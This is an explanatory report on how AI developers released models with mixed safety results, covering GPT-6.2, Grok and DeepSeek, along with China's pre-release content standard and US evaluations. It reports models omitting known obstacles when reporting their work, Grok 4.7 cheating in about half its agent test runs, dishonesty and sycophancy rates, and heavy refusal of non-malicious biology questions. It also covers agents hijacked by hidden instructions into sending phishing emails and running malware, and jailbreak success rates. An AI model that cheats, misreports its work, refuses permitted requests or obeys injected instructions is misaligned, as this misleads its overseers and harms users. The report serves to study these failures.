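OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, the day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Fable 5.2, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 57 on a slightly earlier version of the index. The article also collects complaints from developers who tried the new model on its first day and found it erratic and poor at communicating.

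The safety results were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the system card, reproduces OpenAI's list of highlights. OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly and judges that the adjustment only partly fixed it.

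The setback followed a large gain on OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, where GPT-6 Astra had refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits that gain to new training techniques. A company can evidently lose robustness between versions even when it has recently learned how to improve it.

Moving the refusal boundary only trades harmful compliance against over-refusal. A stricter boundary catches more disguised requests, but it also makes the model refuse more honest ones that look about as dangerous, such as a security researcher's question about a known flaw. For hacking and biological weapons, a stricter boundary is probably worth it because a single harmful request that succeeds could do so much damage.

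SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found a related weakness before the release, having got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test made up of requests for help getting round a biosecurity check, all of which a model should refuse. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models in pre-release testing had refused every time. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the time. In some cases it replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and carried on helping. This reduced the immediate danger, but SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to the original request. This matters for safe completions, because a partly helpful answer is safe only if the help is no use for the harmful purpose.

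SecureBio reported its early findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the updated model refused every request in the test. In every version with the public product's full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked the requests throughout, so an ordinary user of even the early version would have got no help with this task. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, since attackers may find ways past a classifier and OpenAI may switch it off for trusted customers.

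All the versions that SecureBio tested shared the same underlying model, so OpenAI probably fixed the problem through settings rather than new training. The fix may have been the boundary change that the system card describes. The rise from 2.1% to 100% within days shows that outside testing can change a release, but not how the model would respond to dangerous requests outside SecureBio's test.

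SecureBio also separates capability from refusal by leaving refused questions out when it calculates a model's score for biological knowledge. By that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a difficult virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, while human experts averaged 21.6%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, a model with strong safeguards would appear to know less than it does, and removing those safeguards would raise its score even if its knowledge hadn't changed.

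### What a lower score can mean

A decline may be noise. Whether GPT-5.2 Instant's results could be chance depends on how many prompts each score rests on. If a score is the share *p* of *n* answers that pass, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

and a difference of about twice that size is unlikely to be luck. For hate, 107 prompts per model would be enough to make the drop stand out at the usual 95% level. The smaller drop on harassment would need 277. (This treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, fewer would usually do.) A test of any reasonable size would therefore detect the decline on hate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's change of 0.1 points is another matter. At a violation rate of 5%, it would take more than 350,000 prompts to tell that from chance.

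Automated graders make mistakes, and Google relied heavily on this in explaining Gemini 2.5 Flash. The argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a grader misses a share *m* of real violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable answers. A model whose true violation rate is *v* then gets a measured rate of

*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*

If *m* and *f* are the same for the old and new models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, a true rise of 5 points is measured as 4.25 points. Equal error rates therefore make a decline look smaller but can't create one.

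So false positives can explain Google's result only if the grader wrongly flagged the new model's answers more often than the old one's. That could easily have happened, because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less, and a grader is much more likely to wrongly flag a bigoted character's speech in a historical novel than a refusal. But Google's reviewers read only the answers that the grader had flagged, so they could find false positives but not harmful answers that the grader had missed. Google also didn't say how many of the flagged answers were false positives and how many were real but mild violations.

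The stronger part of Google's defence concerns severity. A violation rate counts a tasteless joke and instructions for an attack as one failure each, so a model can fail more often yet do less harm. In OpenAI's safe-completion experiment, the remaining failures became less severe, which a violation rate alone would not have shown. The term "non-egregious" takes some account of severity, but it allows only two grades, and the company that wants to release the model decides which one applies. Publishing a few anonymised examples would let readers judge the severity for themselves.

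A harder test can also explain a lower score, but only when the old and new models were given different tests. Google recalculates both models' results on the revised test, so harder prompts alone can't explain a decline within one model card. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reuses attacks from earlier rounds of testing and adds new ones from its latest automated attackers. A new model may do badly because the new attacks are stronger, so the old model must be tested against them too before the result can be called a regression.

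Test sets can also favour the new model if they are built around earlier models' failures, as OpenAI's challenging conversations may have favoured GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI built the GPT-5.2 tests the same way, the decline on hate is more worrying than it looks, because the new model scored lower despite that advantage.

### Whether to release anyway

A rule against releasing a model with any decline in its safety scores would be unworkable. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one and is tested in ten categories, with each score equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that none falls is 1 in 1,024, so the rule would stop almost every release. It would also encourage developers to make models that refuse harmless requests. Honest companies would be at a disadvantage, because others could avoid declines by testing fewer categories or publishing less. Critics know about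 these declines because Google and OpenAI reported them, and businesses that use the models can respond by adding their own filters.

Disclosing a lower safety score doesn't protect the people whom the released model insults or endangers, most of whom will never read a model card. Nor does it limit later declines. If a company compares each model only with the one before, five successive losses of three points can each pass as minor and add up to fifteen. Readers usually learn the score and the release decision, but not how the company got from one to the other. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the general criticism that when the steps between a measured behaviour and a release decision are incomplete, the public gets only a summary of the company's judgement.

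On balance, the practice is defensible for mild failures if the company sets a minimum standard in advance and doesn't change it. Google has such a standard for child safety, where Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both had to meet fixed launch thresholds regardless of how they compared with earlier models. Similar thresholds for hate and harassment would have given OpenAI a principled basis for judging GPT-5.2 Instant, because it would have had to decide what failure rate was acceptable on deliberately difficult prompts before seeing the model's 19.8%.

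By that standard, Google's decision on Gemini 2.5 Flash was probably reasonable but poorly documented. The failures seem to have been mild, the old model had refused too much, and a separate team found no real change. Google should have published the starting rates and some examples, and explained why the final version did worse than the preview. GPT-5.2 Instant is harder to defend, because better scores in other categories don't help someone who is being harassed.

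For severe harms, disclosure alone isn't enough, and OpenAI didn't rely on it with GPT-6.2. It changed the models first, kept classifiers in place, and let an outside group check the fix on at least one dangerous task. A company can also release a model to a few users while it works on the safeguards. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google announced the model's benchmark scores straight away but released it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google said that everyone else would have to wait while it gathered feedback and improved the guardrails.

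## Grok: high benchmark scores alongside failures of content

Google and OpenAI at least published the lower safety scores of the models they released. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 with record benchmark scores and no safety results, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in public. Around the end of that year, people used Grok's image tool to digitally undress strangers, including children, in photographs. Grok was clearly both capable and badly behaved, but that alone doesn't show that xAI gained the capability by giving up good behaviour.

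### The posts of July 2025

People can talk to Grok in its own app or address it publicly on X, Musk's social network, where the @grok account replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on Monday 7 July, the company also updated some of the software that prepares the account's replies.

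For the next 16 hours, @grok generalised about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some users had done nothing to provoke this. xAI paused the replies on Tuesday evening and deleted some of the posts.

xAI apologised on Saturday 12 July and blamed the software update. The update had revived old code that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, so extremist posts could draw extremist replies. The company stressed that this code was independent of the language model itself. Musk's own explanations don't fit that account well. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the day of the apology, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had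 spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

### Grok 4 and its late model card

Musk and several colleagues presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes an event built around benchmark scores, and xAI reported records on several tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. Outside testers' results largely agreed with xAI's. Artificial Analysis ranked xAI first on its Intelligence Index for the first time, according to Runtime's *Don't rank Grok*, and found that Grok 4 beat the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GPQA's science questions.

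*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched X for Musk's statements and answered accordingly. When they asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler", probably because it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier posts.

xAI published no system card with the launch, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out a week later. Safety researchers at rival companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI joked that even DeepSeek's R1, an easy model to jailbreak, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", in a post quoted by Futurism. Both men work for competitors whose industry has a mixed record. Google had been weeks late with its card for Gemini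 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. But xAI had released what it called the smartest AI in the world, so it couldn't use OpenAI's excuse.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Its refusal results look excellent. Grok 4 answered almost none of the requests for help with serious crimes, and at most 1% when the requests included a jailbreak. It did worse as an agent, completing 14% of malicious tasks in a test called AgentHarm.

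Even a perfect refusal score would not have been evidence about the July posts, because the test covers crimes such as terrorism, hacking, drug production and the sexual exploitation of children, but not hate speech or harassment. xAI had also run the test incorrectly. The card describes thousands of requests in six languages, but xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, that it had tested only the English ones. When xAI tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the model's two versions answered 5% and 7% of harmful requests.

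### The image scandal

In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to undress children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt. She puts the number of such images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be lower.

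Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review by a group that advises families, covered Grok's app, website and X account. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation. Apple's store listed the app as suitable from age 13.

X first responded in early January 2026 by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users and made them easier to identify, but the tool could still undress people in images. About a week later, X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

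Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case. The European Commission is also investigating, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle, writing in December 2026, describes that inquiry as a test the Commission has yet to pass, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

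The Commission had already fined X €120 million in late 2025. That fine was for the blue checkmarks on X accounts, which regulators considered deceptive (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging it in court with the support of the US government, so a fine over Grok could well meet the same resistance.

### The argument for fewer refusals

xAI's policy is to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law and to answer other sensitive or controversial ones. It argues that a model sees too little context to tell bad intentions from curiosity, so refusing on suspicion turns away many honest people. This is a reasonable view, since harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

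Musk also wants Grok to be blunt about politics. In February 2026 he praised Grok 4.20 for answering "No" when asked whether the United States is on stolen land, while competing models called the question complex. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* quotes an xAI spokesperson who promised "unfiltered, evidence‑based answers", but a one-word answer to a contested moral question is an opinion.

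xAI's own tests treat such opinions as a possible fault. For Grok 4, it asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a second model scored the difference in tone from 0 to 1. The average was 0.36. A later version of the test also counts it as bias when a model gives an opinion where it should stay neutral, and Grok 4.5 did one or the other 20.4% of the time.

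The case for open speech doesn't justify the worst failures, and xAI hasn't claimed it does. The company apologised for the July posts and bans the sexual exploitation of children.

### Two numerical limits

xAI did something that Google and OpenAI had not done for hate and harassment, which was to publish numbers that a model had to meet before release. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. It took six, and Grok 4 came out in the meantime. The finished Risk Management Framework, which xAI (2025) published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, sets two limits. A model must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in a test called MASK, and it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

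MASK prompts a model in a situation where lying would be useful, then prompts it neutrally for the same information to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the number of questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief under pressure, divided by the total number of questions. Questions on which it has no consistent belief therefore lower the rate. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts 490 of them, its official rate is 49%, just within the limit, although it lied on 61% of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

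| Model | Dishonesty rate | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | original |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | original |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | original |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | modified |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | regraded |

Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, broke the limit within a week of the limit's publication. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says the result raised no serious concern because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The same card says xAI ran the test because people could use the model that way. A post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that the framework makes no exception for particular uses, and calls the limits "near-meaningless" even for models that meet them.

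xAI's suggested cause is more interesting than its excuse. It had trained the model to answer everything that didn't show clear intent to do something forbidden, and thought this might have made it less honest. A model that declines to answer can't lie, so training against over-refusal could easily raise the dishonesty rate.

Grok 4.1 with reasoning only just passed, with a rate of 49%. The margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 3 points, so the true rate could have been above 50%. Grok 4.1 also did worse than Grok 4 on a test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model adopts a user's wrong suggestion. The rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. xAI promoted Grok 4.1 for its more natural conversation and trained it partly on human feedback, so the company may have repeated OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o on a smaller scale.

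The limit on biology and chemistry is harder to check. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of direct restricted questions about biology and none about chemistry, both below 5%. When attackers added text meant to confuse the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model might still have refused some of those, and the framework doesn't specify whether disguised questions count toward the limit.

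xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December. In the version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped them in favour of unspecified "risk tiers" and an overall judgement. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the MASK result is only "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI had also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is defensible, because a model that plays a dishonest salesman on request isn't deceiving the person who asked. But it means that nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 would have passed the old limit easily under the new grading, so xAI probably didn't drop the limit to get them released. It did give up a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

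### Grok in 2026

Outside testers found Grok weaker on safety than its competitors at the start of the year. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models on standard safety benchmarks, some with the easier prompts removed. Grok 4.1 Fast behaved safely 66.6% of the time, and the other four between 80% and 92%. The report also ranked Grok last or near last overall, but that ranking is less convincing. Grok's score against jailbreaks, 46.4%, was the second best of the five, and the report gives the same figure for Grok on two other tests, which looks like a copying error.

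Grok 4.20 improved in some ways and got worse in others. xAI was already promoting it in February, but the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) dates from April. The model was better at judging how likely its answers were to be right, and less likely to encourage users' delusions. It refused almost every harmful request in conversation, but as an agent it complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's share. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was reading succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

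According to the same card, xAI had made the model better at following its system prompt, and as a side effect it also followed prompts that encouraged misuse. Its rate of cooperation with misuse under such prompts was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4. Google had described a similar effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed instructions more closely but broke more content rules.

By July 2026 xAI was selling Grok mainly as a tool for programming and office work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026) noted in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that Grok 4.5 had again come out without a model card. According to the card xAI published afterwards, the model complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in six languages. The table compares Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6, released in August, using figures from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

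| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| xAI's own set of jailbreaks that worked | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on suicide and self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Non-malicious but sensitive biology questions refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |

Grok 4.6 became much better at resisting the jailbreaks xAI had collected but did worse on StrongREJECT, a public test. Perhaps xAI had trained it against attacks like those in its own collection, in which case the first result is weak evidence that it can resist new ones. xAI has also moved far from its public argument against refusals. The company now refuses about nine in ten biology questions that it classes as non-malicious (last row), because the answers could also help someone make a weapon.

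Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* announced the next model together with its model card, an improvement on the previous summer. But good refusal scores don't guarantee honest work. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs in outside tests of AI agents.

### Model, instructions and product

The July posts came from the version of Grok in use before Grok 4, so different models produced the record scores and the praise of Hitler. There is also no sign that refusing to write such posts would have lowered scores in mathematics or science.

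xAI was probably right that something outside the model set off the posts, since they began with a software update and the company stopped them without training a new model. But a robust model would have refused to praise Hitler even with instructions to be politically incorrect and match a user's tone. Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant describes a weakness in the model. The Grok 4 card points the same way, because xAI relied on the system prompt for much of the model's honesty and many of its refusals. Safeguards of this kind are cheap and quick to change, but a careless edit can remove them just as quickly.

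The image scandal was mostly a product failure. Grok's language model writes text and calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures, so its scores on science questions have no bearing on what the tool will draw. xAI's refusal tests didn't cover the tool. The Grok 4.1 model card, published only weeks before the scandal, listed filters against child sexual abuse material and reported low rates of harmful answers, but both applied only to text. xAI had also let people edit a stranger's photograph and publish the result in a single public reply. Either a better-behaved image model or a rule against editing other people's photographs would have prevented much of the harm.

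Grok 4.20's obedience to bad instructions is the best evidence here of a conflict inside the model. Most of the other failures seem to have happened because xAI tested for the problem only after release, or not at all. Grok 4.5 was more capable than Grok 4.1 and, on xAI's figures, better at refusing harmful requests, so the earlier weakness wasn't a necessary result of making the model more capable.

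### What the failures cost xAI

The commercial damage seems to have been limited. Within a week of the July posts, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, reportedly dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts, but signed a deal with the company that September. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the images, then restored access within about three weeks.

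Large distributors kept selling Grok. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, its sales page for business customers, warns that the company's own tests found the model "less aligned" than the other models it sells this way, with a higher risk of harmful content. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists that model as generally available from 21 August 2026, seven months after the image scandal. Business customers can add their own filters and don't need Grok's image tool, which may be why the scandal mattered less to them.

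SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In June the combined company held the largest initial public offering on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its filing for investors disclosed investigations in several countries and multiple class-action lawsuits, and warned of possible bans, according to AgentUpdate's summary. The filing also reported that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March. Without a figure from before the scandal, it is unclear whether Grok lost users.

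Better models also won over some doubters. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, the software developer Osmani admits to having been sceptical of earlier Grok launches but calls this model's improvement real. The lawsuits and the European investigation could still be expensive. Companies that rejected Grok because of its record are harder to count, since few would have had reason to announce it.

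## DeepSeek and China's content tests before release

xAI set its own numerical limits and later dropped them. In China the limits come from state standards bodies, and a company must report its results against them when it registers a chatbot for public use. DeepSeek works under these rules. When the US government tested its models in 2025, using different tests, they did badly.

### How registration works

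China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures set no pass marks for this assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a technical document numbered TC260-003 supplied them in early 2024.

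That document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity committee. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025, GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but a company that wants to register has little reason to ignore it. AI companies helped draft both versions, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) on the first and DeepSeek on the second.

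A company can assess itself or hire an outside firm. Under the 2024 rules, it marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and three responsible managers sign a self-assessment. If the company has tried and failed to meet a requirement, it describes how it plans to meet it, and the overall verdict becomes "partially met". Missing a pass mark therefore doesn't automatically block a launch, and much depends on how the regulator treats an imperfect report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's text and questions in a note whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

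### The questions and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | subverting the state, harming the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
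| Violating other people's rights | 7 | endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

To test for these risks, the company builds three banks of questions, which it has to update at least once a month.

| Question bank | Smallest size | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of every risk |
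| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

People grade the first sample by hand, and the company also runs a test with keywords and classifiers. Both results have to reach 90%. The first pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it.

Under the last row, a model can also fail by refusing too much. The row's questions cover subjects that a nervous developer would prefer its model to avoid, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If the questions were typical of the requests in the earlier hypothetical comparison, only model C would pass, because model A would refuse 10% of the harmless ones and model B would refuse only 90% of the harmful ones.

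A model passes the last test if it refuses no more than 15 of 300 questions, a sample small enough for luck to matter. A model that would refuse 6% of such questions in the long run, which is over the 5% limit, still has a better than one in four chance of passing.

A model also can't answer a delicate question about Chinese history freely, because content that harms the national image counts against it in the first test. It has to give an acceptable answer, which may be why Chinese models often give the official view instead of declining. The 2024 version told companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes the result as guidance of public opinion rather than simple censorship, and found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance.

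### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every capability test, but the size of the lead varied. In figures CAISI published that December, the lead was about one point on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro (90.2% to 89.0%), 12 points on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and about 33 points on the hacking challenges of Cybench (73.5% to 40.0%).

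The gap in resistance to attack was far wider. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

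CAISI's remaining test of behaviour measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US models, though the rates were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for US models. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. If each question was scored pass or fail, chance could explain the gap in English but not the one in Chinese.

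### Why a question bank doesn't measure resistance to attack

A model can pass China's test and still fail CAISI's, because China's test doesn't have to include disguised or adversarial questions. The company writes its own questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The test procedure doesn't require different questions for the final grade. Companies must also watch for malicious inputs, but an assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, without attacking the model.

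DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how far apart robust content behaviour and benchmark scores can be. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, so it would easily clear a 95% refusal threshold on similar questions. But low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field, and a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes.

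DeepSeek's models have long been vulnerable to jailbreaks. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26% of them.

Monthly updates could make the Chinese test harder if companies added the latest jailbreaks to their question banks. But companies have little incentive to do this, since a harder bank only lowers their own scores.

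### Newer Chinese models

CAISI, which its parent agency, NIST, now calls CAISSI, has kept testing Chinese models, but its evaluations have not all covered the same things. In December 2025, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the US frontier, though it looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish.

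Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. Attacks tailored to the model eventually worked, but they took more attempts than attacks on other open-weight models and fewer than attacks on the closed US models. GLM-5.2 also refused most overtly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

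However, it never refused to help build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when the task had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The exploit results may explain an apparent contradiction with Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which reports that hackers on Russian-language forums found GLM-5.2 easy to jailbreak. Hackers who don't mention a criminal purpose may need little jailbreaking to get its help.

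Later tests focused on hacking. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit-building, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

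### Whose standard

Robustness means keeping to a standard, and the US and Chinese governments disagree about the standard. A plain account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would do well in CAISI's evaluation and would probably fail China's tests, while an answer that repeated the Chinese government's version would get the opposite results. A model that gives that version however users reword the question is therefore robust by China's standard but consistently misleading by CAISI's.

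Whether Kimi K2 Thinking behaves better in English or Chinese also depends on the standard. It does better in English by CAISI's measure, but by the Chinese standard its English answers lack the required behaviour. The 2025 version of the Chinese standard, unlike the 2024 version, requires questions in every language that a service supports, so a developer that followed it closely might well close this gap by making the English answers more like the Chinese ones.

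The standards also differ in what they leave out. China's list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include hacking or biological weapons, although one item covers anything else that the law prohibits. The 2024 version had warnings for companies about malware and about biological and chemical weapons, but they were in a chapter of general provisions that isn't in the 2025 version. CAISI doesn't set a limit on over-refusal in these evaluations.

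The two standards still aren't equally good. CAISI counts narratives that it considers inaccurate or misleading, and anyone can check those judgements against the historical evidence. A true statement can harm a country's image, so a model trained to protect that image will sometimes have to be less truthful. The standards disagree much less outside politics. Both governments object to helping terrorists, so the jailbreak results count against DeepSeek by either standard.

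Not every slanted answer comes from Chinese rules. CEPA, a US think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about Russian atrocities in Bucha, added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". That looks like official guidance. In another study, which asked seven questions about the war in Ukraine, DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several Russian answers. The Russian text it learned from could explain those answers as well as Chinese rules could.

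### Objections to the US evaluation

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation after the government's AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" which showed that "American AI dominates". A body with that assignment could easily choose tests that favour American models.

The main security finding holds despite this objection, because the Cisco and FAR.AI tests produced much the same result. Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk and only four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAISI also committed to a set of benchmarks before it tested V4 Pro, and it has published results that favour Chinese companies,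 such as V4 Pro's lower cost on five of seven benchmarks. The objection applies more strongly to the narrative test, because its results depend on which narratives CAISI chose to include.

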